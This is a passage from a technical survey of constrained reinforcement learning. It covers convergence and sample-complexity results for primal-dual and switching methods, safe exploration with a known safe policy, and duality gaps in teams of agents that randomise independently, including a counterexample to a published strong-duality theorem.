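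The multiplier never rises above $\lambda^* + \eta$, where $\lambda^*$ is a best multiplier, because once it exceeds $\lambda^*$, every policy that maximises the Lagrangian meets the limit. Squaring the update and summing over $t$ shows that the average of $\lambda_t(J_c(\pi_t) - d)$ is at least $-\eta/2$. Since $\pi_t$ maximises the Lagrangian, $J_r(\pi_t)$ is at least $v(d) + \lambda_t(J_c(\pi_t) - d)$, where $v(d)$ is the best feasible reward. The average reward is therefore at least $v(d) - \eta/2$. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$, the average reward falls short of $v(d)$ by at most $1/(2\sqrt T)$, and the average violation is at most $\lambda^*/\sqrt T + 1/T$. The Slater condition gives a bound on $\lambda^*$.

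### One improvement step per round

This version solves a complete decision problem in every round. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyse a cheaper method, first published in 2020, that takes one improvement step instead. Let $A_t(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$: how much more the agent earns, under the reward $r - \lambda_t c$, if it takes $a$ once and then returns to its current policy. The new policy is

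$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\alpha A_t(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and the sign $\propto$ stands for rescaling the probabilities in each state so that they sum to 1. This is a natural policy gradient step. An ordinary gradient step hardly changes the policy in states that the agent rarely visits, while the natural gradient removes that dependence.

In the example, the update multiplies the odds of taking the risk, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\alpha(1-\lambda)}$. Let both step sizes be 1 and start from $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$. By the fourth round $p$ has reached 0.90 and the multiplier $\lambda$ has passed 1, so $p$ starts to fall. But the policy's cost is still far above the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising, to almost 3 in the eighth round. By the ninth round $p$ has dropped to 0.02. It then takes another seven rounds for $\lambda$ to fall below 1,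 and the agent earns almost nothing during that time.

Smaller steps slow these swings without damping them. When the two step sizes are equal, one can measure the distance from the solution by

$$\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2 + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{p} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{1-p},$$

which is zero only at $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$. As a function of $\lambda$ and the logarithm of the odds, this distance is convex, and each update moves at a right angle to its slope. So no update ever reduces it, except when the multiplier hits the end of its permitted interval. The policy and the multiplier circle the solution and drift outwards.

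Ding and colleagues nevertheless prove that the averages converge to the global optimum. They assume the Slater condition with constant $\xi$, finitely many states and actions, and exact values for every policy. In raw totals, after $T$ rounds the average shortfall in reward and the average violation are at most

$$\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2/\xi + 4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

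Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but both are loose. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first falls to a tenth of the largest possible total only after 490,000 rounds, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ only after 49 million. The advance was to prove convergence to the global optimum at a known rate even though the reward isn't concave in the policy. Earlier proofs for such methods were either asymptotic or guaranteed only a locally optimal policy.

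The same paper has a weaker theorem for the plain version, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects back onto the valid probabilities. The method's errors shrink only as $1/T^{1/4}$, and the bound grows with the number of states and actions. The theorem also requires an initial policy whose reward is at least that of the best feasible one. The policy that maximizes reward while ignoring the costs qualifies, but it will usually violate the limit.

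*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to objectives that are concave, but not necessarily linear, in the occupancy measure. For example, an agent may have to imitate an expert by minimising the distance between their occupancy measures while keeping a cost within its limit. Under the Slater condition, and with a policy class rich enough to produce every occupancy measure, the shortfall and the violation both shrink as $T^{-1/3}$, or as $T^{-1/2}$ if the objective is strongly concave. A variant of the algorithm adds a pessimistic term that makes the constraint slightly stricter, which removes the violation entirely while the reward still converges at the same rate.

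### Switching between reward and cost

After the constraint is satisfied again, a high multiplier can take many rounds to come down, as in the example. In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) propose constraint-rectified policy optimisation, an algorithm without multipliers. In every round it estimates all the costs of the current policy. If each cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm adds the current policy to a list of candidates and takes one step to increase the reward. Otherwise it takes one step to reduce one of the costs above this threshold. At the end it outputs a policy drawn at random from the list.

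Suppose the tolerance in the example is 0.02, each step multiplies or divides the odds of taking the risk by $e^{0.5}$, and $p$ starts at 0.2. The first step raises $p$ to 0.29. This is within the tolerance, so the next step raises it to 0.40. That exceeds the tolerance, so the following step lowers it to 0.29, and the policy then keeps alternating between the two values. Of these two, only the policy with $p = 0.29$ goes on the list. So CRPO can also oscillate, but if its cost estimates are accurate, every policy it might output exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance. The primal-dual average lacks this property because it can include policies that always take the risk. CRPO still uses infeasible policies during training.

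Xu and colleagues prove that, with natural gradient steps, the shortfall from the global optimum and the constraint violation both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, even if the first policy is infeasible. When a parametric function approximates the policy, they also claimed a $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the violation, faster than the $1/T^{1/4}$ then known for primal-dual methods. Ding and colleagues have since proved $1/\sqrt T$ for their own method in that setting, up to the approximation error, so this advantage no longer holds.

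### Guarantees for the last policy

With a known finite model, one can average the policies' occupancy measures and recover a single stationary policy. A learner that has no model, or that uses a large neural network, can't do this, so it has to store every policy and draw one at random to act. An operator who draws once from the ten-round cycle above and uses that policy permanently has a three in ten chance of getting one with cost 1.

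Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make this objection to mixtures and show the natural gradient method oscillating on a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. Like several earlier groups, they steady the algorithm by changing the objective slightly. They add a bonus for randomness, equal to a small weight $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy. For every multiplier there is then exactly one best policy, which in the risky/safe example takes the risk with probability

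$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ this probability falls smoothly as the multiplier $\lambda$ increases, and it passes 0.3 at $\lambda = 1.085$. So a fixed multiplier can single out the policy of taking the risk 30 per cent of the time once the entropy bonus gives the agent a reason to randomise. The bonus distorts the objective by an amount of order $\tau$. A small $\tau$ limits this distortion but makes the policy very sensitive to $\lambda$. Near the solution, an error of 0.01 in $\lambda$ changes $p$ by about 0.02 when $\tau = 0.1$ and by about 0.2 when $\tau = 0.01$.

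Their faster variants also shrink the multiplier a little in each round, which works like friction but introduces its own bias. If the friction term has a weight of 0.01, the policy in the example settles at about 0.31 instead of 0.3.

The convergence rates depend on how much policy optimization the algorithm does in each round. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in both reward and violation after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, if the algorithm solves the policy problem almost exactly before each change of the multiplier. With a single policy step per round, it needs $1/\varepsilon^5$ evaluations, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the first policy is already close to the best one for the first multiplier. With $K$ steps per round, the exponent is $2 + 3/2^K$, which is about 2.4 for three steps.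 These theorems assume the Slater condition and, in their basic form, exact gradients. Several earlier results give seemingly better rates, such as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, but according to Lu and colleagues, these rates depend on constants that may be unbounded or hold only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. Most of the earlier results also assume that the agent starts in every state with positive probability, which is false for a robot that always starts from its charging station.

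An agent that learns from its own experience must also explore. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, combine the two kinds of regularisation with optimistic value estimates, which encourage the agent to try actions it knows little about. For finite models, they reduce the bound on the number of episodes needed for an $\varepsilon$-accurate last policy from the order of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. They also cover linear models, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. The bound for these models depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. On a synthetic linear problem, their method was stable, while the version without regularisation oscillated more.

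### The price of tolerating no violation

Most of these guarantees allow a small violation. To find out what it costs to rule this out, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, count how many samples a learner needs from a simulator that returns a random next state for any pair of state and action. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility it may fall short by $\varepsilon$ but may not exceed the limit at all. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the numbers of samples in the two cases are, up to logarithmic factors,

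$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\xi^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the Slater constant, in raw totals like $\varepsilon$. The first is the number that the problem requires without any constraint. For the second, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so on the hardest problems no algorithm can do substantially better.

The extra factor arises because a learner that knows the costs of policies only to within $\Delta$ has to aim for a limit that is stricter by $\Delta$. We can bound the lost reward by mixing the best policy with one that keeps the full margin $\xi$, giving the second a weight of $\Delta/\xi$. The mixture meets the stricter limit and loses at most a fraction $\Delta/\xi$ of the largest possible total reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner must choose $\Delta = (1-\gamma)\,\xi\,\varepsilon$.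 Estimating costs to within $\Delta$ takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples, and substituting for $\Delta$ gives the second bound.

The ratio between the bounds is one over the square of the normalised Slater constant. In the risky/safe example that constant is 0.3, so requiring strict feasibility multiplies the bound by about 11. If the safe action had a cost of 0.27 instead of 0, the constant would be 0.03 and the factor about 1,100. As the constant shrinks to zero, the number of samples grows without limit.

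Relaxed feasibility avoids the dependence on $\xi$ because the learner can loosen the limit instead of tightening it. The loosened problem has slack of at least the amount by which the limit was loosened, which keeps its multipliers bounded even if the original problem has almost no slack. Vaswani and colleagues solve the estimated model with the primal-dual updates described above, so the output is again a mixture of policies. Their algorithm takes $\xi$ as an input, but they show that a learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\xi^2)$ further samples.

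Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) had already tightened the limit in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, using a simulator, and reduced the samples needed for zero violation from the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Vaswani and colleagues improve on that by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the two results are put on the same scale. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several constraints, where the relevant constant is the largest margin that one policy can keep on all of them at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same factor $1/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ for strict feasibility when the objective is a long-run average.

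A simulator that can start from any state is a strong assumption, because a real learner has to reach a state before it can try an action there. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that in finite models, learning without such a simulator takes hardly any more samples. For episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ for strict feasibility. Both match the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, and the ratio of the first to the second is again the square of the normalised margin, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm adds a bonus to the rewards of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their costs, so it is optimistic about both. For strict feasibility it offsets this optimism by tightening the limit by $\xi\varepsilon/(2H)$,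 and it needs $\xi$ as an input. The zero-violation guarantee covers the mixture that the algorithm returns at the end, but the policies it tries along the way may exceed the limit.

### Violations during learning

Theorems about the learning process usually bound the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best feasible policy. Many, including those of Liu and colleagues, also add up the constraint violations over all episodes and let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. In each ten-round cycle of the primal-dual example, three rounds exceed the limit by 0.7 and seven stay 0.3 below it, so the violations sum to zero. If only the excesses count, the total is 2.1 per cycle and grows for as long as the algorithm runs.

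For the stricter measure, which gives no credit for safe episodes, Zuo and Stradi (2026) report in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that Efroni and co-authors (2020) used linear programming to keep both the regret and the sum of the excesses to the order of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, and that a 2025 paper achieved the same with policy optimisation. The average excess per episode then shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Bounds are weaker in some other settings, such as linear models with a long-run average objective, where *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the best known bound on regret and violation from the order of $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$, with $T$ counting single steps.

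The strictest requirement is that the policy be feasible in every episode, including the first. A learner that knows nothing about the costs can't guarantee this, because any policy it tries might be infeasible. The methods that do guarantee it start from a known policy whose cost is below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$. DOPE, the exception in the table by Wachi and colleagues, guarantees feasibility during training in the same way.

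Zuo and Stradi study a hard version of this problem. The transitions are fixed and the costs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may choose new losses (negative rewards) before every episode. They start from S-OPS, an algorithm that randomly picks either a promising new policy or the known safe one at the beginning of each episode. It sets the probabilities so that the expected cost stays within the limit even if the new policy has the highest cost consistent with the data.

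Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe policy has a cost of 0.2, and the new policy is known only to have a cost of at most 1. S-OPS can then run the new policy with probability $\tfrac18$ in each episode, because $\tfrac18\times 1 + \tfrac78\times 0.2 = 0.3$. If the safe policy had zero cost, this probability could rise to $\tfrac{3}{10}$. A larger margin below the limit allows more exploration, so a learner that starts with a very cautious policy learns faster than one that starts near the limit. The guarantee covers the expected cost before S-OPS draws a policy, so an episode that uses the new policy may still have a cost of 1.

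The margin $\kappa$ of the known policy may be much smaller than $\xi$, the largest margin that any policy can keep. The new algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by searching for a safer policy. It finds one with a margin of at least $\xi/2$ within about $1/(\kappa\xi)$ episodes, stays feasible during the search, and then uses that policy as its fallback. Its regret is of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\xi} + \frac{1}{\kappa\,\xi},$$

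and Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The original bound for S-OPS was of the order of $\sqrt T/\kappa^2$ for small margins, and they also improve that to $\sqrt T/\kappa$. With $\xi = 0.3$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and 10,000 episodes, and leaving out constants, the three bounds are about 670 for MA-OPS, 1,000,000 for the original analysis of S-OPS and 10,000 for the improved one. If an episode can lose at most 1, only the first is informative.

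When no safe policy is known, a related algorithm from 2025 learns one, with some constraint violations early on. Their total is at most of order $1/\xi^4$, however long the learner continues. The other methods in this section don't require a known safe policy. CRPO can start from an infeasible policy, and the primal-dual theorems assume only that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. Many of the primal-dual algorithms do, however, need a lower bound on that margin to set the range of the multiplier.

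### What the proofs assume

The sharpest rates are for finite models, where the sample bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. Even a modest camera image has more possible values than any learner could visit. Linear models replace the number of states with the number of features, but the features must then describe the problem very accurately. Lu and colleagues extend their result to policies built from linear features, and allow an approximation error of order $\varepsilon^4$ for a final error of $\varepsilon$. The earlier results they compare against for the same kind of policy allow only $\varepsilon^8$ or $\varepsilon^{16}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, these errors are $10^{-4}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$, and nobody can verify such accuracy for a neural network on a realistic task.

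The learner must also see enough of the environment. Some proofs guarantee this by assuming exact gradients, a simulator that can start in any state, or a starting distribution that covers every state. The online results of Liu and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues instead rely on optimism, which deliberately sends the agent to states it knows little about. This is reasonable for learning a video game but a poor way to learn to drive, because the agent may violate safety constraints while exploring. Zuo and Stradi show that an agent can explore within its constraints, provided it is given a safe policy and a correct bound on that policy's cost.

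Every theorem also assumes that the cost signal is correct. Ding, Vaswani, Liu and their colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost function. Vaswani and colleagues justify this on the grounds that costs are easier to estimate than transitions. That is true when the errors are random noise, but not when they are systematic. Suppose a sensor in the risky/safe example misses one risky action in four. The agent can then take the risky action with probability 0.4 and still measure a cost of 0.3, which meets the limit. Its true cost is 0.4, a third above the limit, no matter how many samples it collects.

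## Counterexamples from teams of two agents

A single agent's learning algorithm can rely on an optimal policy existing whenever any policy is feasible, and on the Lagrangian dual having the same value as that optimal policy. A team whose members randomise independently also has an optimal policy whenever a feasible one exists, but the dual can have a different value, even in games small enough to solve by hand.

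### A best policy still exists

In a finite team problem, a stationary product policy is a finite list of probabilities, one for each agent, state and action. The discounted reward and costs change continuously with these probabilities, so the feasible lists form a closed and bounded set. A global optimum therefore exists whenever some stationary product policy is feasible, just as it does with a single agent.

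The argument does not use convexity, so it carries over from one agent to several. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) extends its main step to teams whose agents see different parts of a hidden state and remember everything they have seen. With finitely many actions and countably many possible observations, the attainable occupancy measures (taken over whole histories instead of states) form a compact set, the counterpart of "closed and bounded" in infinitely many dimensions. If the costs are also bounded below, an optimum exists whenever at least one policy is feasible.

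Finding the optimum is another matter, because the reward may have several local maxima.

### Independence as a quadratic equation

One can solve the linear programme by treating the team as a single agent that chooses a joint action. Alatur and colleagues point out that the solution is a distribution over joint actions, which may not split into separate policies for the agents.

Chen and colleagues work out which equations one has to add to the linear programme to exclude such solutions. For two agents, let $x(s,a_1,a_2)$ be the share of time in state $s$ with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The measure belongs to a product policy exactly when, for every state and every pair of actions,

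$$x(s,a_1,a_2)\sum_{a_1',a_2'}x(s,a_1',a_2') \;=\; \Bigl(\sum_{a_2'}x(s,a_1,a_2')\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{a_1'}x(s,a_1',a_2)\Bigr).$$

Dividing both sides by the square of the state's total share gives the definition of independence, which is that the probability of the pair equals the product of the two agents' probabilities. With more than two agents, each agent has one such equation, relating it to all the others combined.

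Each side multiplies two unknown shares, so the equations are quadratic. If each agent has two actions, they reduce to one equation per state, which multiplies the shares at opposite corners of the two-by-two table:

$$x(s,1,1)\,x(s,2,2) = x(s,1,2)\,x(s,2,1).$$

The traffic light example from the introduction shows why the set of permitted measures is not convex. "A goes, B waits" has a share of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere, so both sides of the equation are 0. The same is true of "B goes, A waits". Their average has a share of 1/2 in each of two opposite corners, so one side of the equation is 1/4 and the other is 0. A convex set would contain this average, but the equation rules it out.

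Cost limits and independence cause no difficulty on their own. A single agent with cost limits has no independence equations and can use linear programming. A team without cost limits has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. A team with cost limits may need to randomise, and independence then restricts how it can do so. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for linear programmes with quadratic equations of this kind.

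A non-convex set of measures doesn't by itself produce a duality gap, as Rozada and colleagues' result on deterministic policies showed. To determine whether there is a gap, one also has to look at the attainable totals of reward and cost.

### A game with a gap of 0.41

Alatur and colleagues use a game that two agents play once to prove that a gap can occur. Each agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and both receive the same reward: 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they choose differently. The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2.

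Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose action 2. The expected reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$ and the expected cost is $pq$. For a given cost $k = pq$, the reward is highest when $p + q$ is as small as possible, which happens when both probabilities equal $\sqrt k$. The best reward at cost $k$ is then

$$3 - 2\sqrt k + 3k.$$

This starts at 3 when $k = 0$, falls to 2.67 at $k = 1/9$, and climbs back to 3 at $k = 4/9$. At the limit, $k = 1/2$, it is $4.5 - \sqrt 2$, or about 3.09. So in the best product policy, each agent chooses action 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71. (Alatur and colleagues also print the value as 3 in one place, but that is the reward for always choosing action 1.)

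To find the dual value, we maximise the Lagrangian over policies for each multiplier $\lambda$, then minimise the result over $\lambda$. The Lagrangian equals $3 + \lambda/2$ if both agents choose action 1 and $4 - \lambda/2$ if both choose action 2. No other policy gives a value above the larger of these two. The two lines cross at $\lambda = 1$, so the dual value is 3.5 and the duality gap is $\sqrt 2 - 1$, about 0.41.

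The gap arises entirely because the agents sometimes choose different actions. At $\lambda = 1$, the Lagrangian of any joint policy is 3.5 minus the probability that they do so. Under the best product policy, they match on action 2 half of the time and on action 1 about 9 per cent of the time, and they choose different actions in the remaining 41 per cent.

It also follows that only two product policies maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. In one, both agents always choose action 1, which is safe but earns a reward of only 3. In the other, both always choose action 2, which has a cost of 1, twice the limit. A policy obtained by solving the dual problem may therefore be unsafe.

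In this game, no multiplier makes the global optimum a maximiser of the Lagrangian, whereas in the risky/safe example the optimal policy was at least among the maximisers. The global optimum meets the limit exactly, so its Lagrangian is 3.09 for every multiplier, while the maximum is always at least 3.5.

If both agents see the same fair coin toss, they can both choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. This earns 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2, so a correlated policy attains the dual value. The agents choose action 2 together half of the time under both this policy and the best product policy, so the coin adds no risk and only prevents them from choosing different actions.

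The gap depends on the limit $d$. For $d$ between 0 and 1, a team with a shared coin earns $3 + d$. An independent team earns 3 as long as $d$ is at most 4/9, and $3 - 2\sqrt d + 3d$ above that. At a limit of 0.4, for example, the independent team can do no better than always choosing action 1, while a shared coin would raise its reward to 3.4. At $d = 0$ and $d = 1$ there is no gap, because the best policy is deterministic.

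The best reward, as a function of the limit, was concave for a single agent. For the independent team, it is flat up to a limit of 4/9 and then curves upwards, and the dual value follows the straight line above it.

The Slater condition still bounds the multipliers, but the bound now uses the dual value instead of the best feasible reward. In this game the dual value is 3.5, and always choosing action 1 gives a reward of 3 with a constraint margin of 1/2. The multiplier is therefore at most $(3.5 - 3)/0.5 = 1$, which is its exact value. Using the best product reward of 3.09 instead would give a bound of 0.17, and an algorithm that searched only up to 0.17 would miss the best multiplier.

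Alatur and colleagues mention that earlier Lagrangian methods for teams had done well in experiments but lacked theoretical guarantees. Their counterexample rules out a general proof of strong duality. It doesn't contradict the experimental results, since a single game cannot show how often duality gaps arise in practice.

### What the gap measures

Chen and colleagues explain when a team has a gap. Once the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian is the reward of a team without constraints. Some deterministic joint policy maximises it, and that policy is a product policy. The dual value is therefore the same whether the agents randomise independently or jointly. If they randomise jointly, they are in effect a single agent, whose duality gap is zero, so the dual value equals the best reward of any feasible joint policy, correlated ones included. Hence

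$$\text{duality gap} = \text{best feasible joint reward} - \text{best feasible product reward}.$$

The gap is the amount the team would gain from a shared signal. It is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy is correlated.

Some teams gain nothing from a shared coin. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two agents choose between actions 0 and 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 1/2, and earn 1 when both choose 0. A constraint requires them to choose the same action, whether 0 or 1, often enough for a discounted total of at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. Always choosing 0 gives the highest possible reward and satisfies the constraint, so the optimum is deterministic and there is no gap. The two risk-takers in the introduction, who shared a limit on their summed cost, have no gap either. Their rewards and costs are sums of separate terms for each agent, so only each agent's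 own probabilities matter, and a shared coin can't improve on private ones.

The example with which Chen and colleagues prove that a gap can occur is a variant of the matching game. The agents now earn 1 whenever they match, on either action. There are two safety scores, one that counts the steps on which both choose 0 and one that counts those on which both choose 1. Each score must reach a discounted total of at least 1/8. Let $p$ and $q$ now be the probabilities of choosing 0. The problem is

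$$\max_{p,q}\; 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18.$$

Let $u = \sqrt{pq}$ and $w = \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. Then $u + w$ is at most 1, with equality only when $p = q$. The constraints require both $u$ and $w$ to be at least 1/4, and the reward is $2u^2 + 2w^2$. The reward is largest when $u + w = 1$ and the two numbers are as unequal as the constraints allow, which means 1/4 and 3/4. The best product policies are therefore $p = q = 1/4$ and $p = q = 3/4$, and both earn 5/4.

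The maximum of the Lagrangian is $2 + 2\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) - (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/8$, which is smallest when both multipliers are zero, so the dual value is 2 and the duality gap is 3/4. A team with a shared signal can achieve 2 if the agents always choose the same action and both choose 0 half of the time, for example.

An independent team without constraints would also earn 2, and so would a constrained team with a shared signal. The reward falls by three eighths only when the team is both constrained and independent.

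The multipliers do not reflect this loss. For a single agent, a multiplier of zero would mean that loosening the limit slightly does not increase the best reward. Here both multipliers are zero, yet lowering the two thresholds from 1/8 to 1/32 would raise the best product reward from 1.25 to about 1.56.

A more serious problem is that raising the thresholds may make the constraints infeasible for an independent team without the multipliers showing it. When both thresholds are 1/2, $u$ and $w$ must both be 1/2, so the only feasible product policy is for each agent to toss a fair coin, which earns 1. Above 1/2, no product policy is feasible, although a team with a shared signal can still earn 2 for any thresholds up to 1. The dual value also remains 2 for thresholds above 1/2, and the best multipliers remain zero, whereas a single agent's multipliers grow without bound when its constraints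 are infeasible.

### Shared coins and shared clocks

The formula for the gap suggests letting the agents share a source of randomness as a remedy. Khan and Subramanian (2025) compare ways a team can randomise. An agent can toss a coin before each action, or toss once at the start to choose a plan and then follow it. If every agent tosses privately, choosing a plan at the start adds nothing, because an ordinary product policy in which the agents remember their observations produces the same occupancy measures. A joint draw, which picks all the agents' plans together, can produce measures that no product policy can. With a joint draw, the agents don't need private coins, because a draw over deterministic plans produces every measure that a draw over randomised plans can.

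Khan and Subramanian show that if only finitely many observations are possible, a joint draw is also equivalent to a coordinator. The coordinator is a fictitious agent that sees only the information that all the real agents share. At each step, it randomly picks an instruction for how each agent should respond to its private information.

A team needs little shared randomness when the model is finite and every agent sees the state. The corner argument from the single-agent linear programme shows that a team with $m$ cost limits needs to choose randomly among at most $m + 1$ deterministic joint plans. With one limit, one toss of a suitably weighted coin before the start is enough, and the agents need not communicate afterwards.

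The difference between private and joint draws affects algorithms whose output is a random pick from many rounds. Suppose an algorithm for Alatur and colleagues' game alternates between "both choose action 1" and "both choose action 2". If one draw picks the round for both agents, they earn 3.5 at a cost of 1/2. If each agent keeps its own record and draws its own round, each independently chooses action 2 with probability 1/2. They then earn 2.75, less than if both always chose action 1, at a cost of 1/4. So a guarantee for the average over all rounds holds for the deployed team only if the agents share one draw.

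Agents can sometimes use the step number instead of coin flips. Chen and colleagues let the agents' probabilities depend only on the state, so in their one-state example the probabilities never change. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that this restriction creates the gap. If both agents choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, they match every time and earn $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots = 2$. The first safety score gets 1 from the first step, and the second gets $1/2 + 1/4 + \cdots = 1$ from the rest, so both are well above 1/8. The agents attain the dual value, which closes the gap, without randomising or using any signal except the step number.

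A single agent would gain nothing from such a schedule, because a stationary policy can always match it. The schedule spends half of its discounted time on "both 0" and half on "both 1". The stationary policy with these shares picks one of the two pairs with equal probability at every step, which correlates the agents' actions, so an independent team cannot use it. The theorem that stationary policies are enough therefore fails for independent teams, as does the theorem on duality. Whether a particular team has a gap depends on whether its members may vary their behaviour over time.

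If one agent's clock runs a step late under this schedule, the agents fail to match at the second step and lose 1/2. They still earn 1.5, which is more than the best stationary product policy earns, and both scores stay above their thresholds.

The same method works for Alatur and colleagues' game if the agents play it repeatedly. With a discount factor of 1/2, they can both choose action 2 at the first step and action 1 forever after, which gives a normalised reward of 3.5 and a normalised cost of 1/2. The method doesn't work when the agents decide only once, as in the original game. Two vehicles face such a decision when they meet once at a crossing with no signal that both can see.

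### A conflicting theorem

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) claims that the duality gap of a team is always zero under mild conditions. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agents may not see the full state. The agents in the paper randomise independently, and common randomness is explicitly excluded. The theorem requires finitely many actions, countably many observations, bounded constraint costs and an objective that is bounded on one side. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), a longer paper, restates the theorem and bases a learning method on it.

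Suppose two agents play the game of Alatur and colleagues once and then enter an end state with no rewards or costs. Both agents see the state. There are two states, each agent has two actions, and all rewards and costs are bounded, so the theorem's conditions hold. The Slater condition also holds, with a margin of 1/2, because the agents can both choose action 1 at no cost. A clock does not help, because only one decision counts, and the agents observe nothing random together before they make it. The best product reward is still 3.09 and the dual value is still 3.5, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated.

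The proof goes wrong where it uses convexity. It relies on a minimax theorem, which lets one swap the order of minimising and maximising. Khan and Subramanian minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so they need a Lagrangian that is convex on a convex set of policies. They let each agent draw its policy privately at the start, which makes a team strategy a product of separate probability distributions. To show that the Lagrangian is convex, they cite the linearity of expected value in the distribution, meaning that the expected value under the average of two distributions is the average of their expected values.

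That fact is true, but the average of two products is usually not a product. Averaging "both agents choose action 1 for certain" and "both choose action 2 for certain" gives the shared coin, which the model excludes. Under this kind of averaging, the Lagrangian is linear but the set of team strategies is not convex.

One can instead average each agent's distribution separately. The result is always a product, so the set is convex, but the Lagrangian no longer is. Halfway between the same two strategies, each agent tosses its own fair coin. At $\lambda = 1$, the Lagrangian in terms of rewards is 3.5 at both ends and 3 in the middle. In terms of costs, it is $-3.5$ at both ends and $-3$ in the middle, and a convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. The minimax theorem requires both the set and the Lagrangian to be convex, so it doesn't apply under either kind of averaging.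 The longer paper uses the same step.

The proof that an optimal policy exists does not depend on that step and still holds, since it needs only a compact set of policies and a mild form of continuity. The longer paper's claim that an optimal policy must choose among minimisers of the Lagrangian is false, because the global optimum of the test game is not one of them.

Letting the agents draw their policies jointly can also repair the proof. Their strategies are then all the probability distributions over joint policies. These form a convex set on which the Lagrangian is linear, and Khan and Subramanian already show that the set is compact and that the Lagrangian is continuous enough. Strong duality therefore holds for teams with a shared signal, even when they see only part of the state. In the longer paper, Khan and Subramanian rule out joint draws by forbidding the coordinator to pick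 its instructions at random, so that it matches a team without common randomness. Their 2025 paper lets the coordinator randomise, and its abstract cites past results that joint randomisation is in general necessary for strong duality.

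## Existence theorems for equilibria under constraints

A team with a common reward has a best product policy whenever it has a feasible one. Agents with separate rewards usually have no policy that is best for all of them, so the question becomes whether a constrained Nash equilibrium exists. Every finite discounted Markov game without constraints has an equilibrium, but a constrained game can have feasible policies and still have no equilibrium. The existence theorems differ mainly in the assumptions they use to exclude such games.

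### Feasible responses that move

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. The proof assigns to each joint policy the set of best replies to it, meaning the joint policies in which every player does as well as possible against the others' current choices. An equilibrium is a joint policy that is a best reply to itself, or in other words a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under three conditions:

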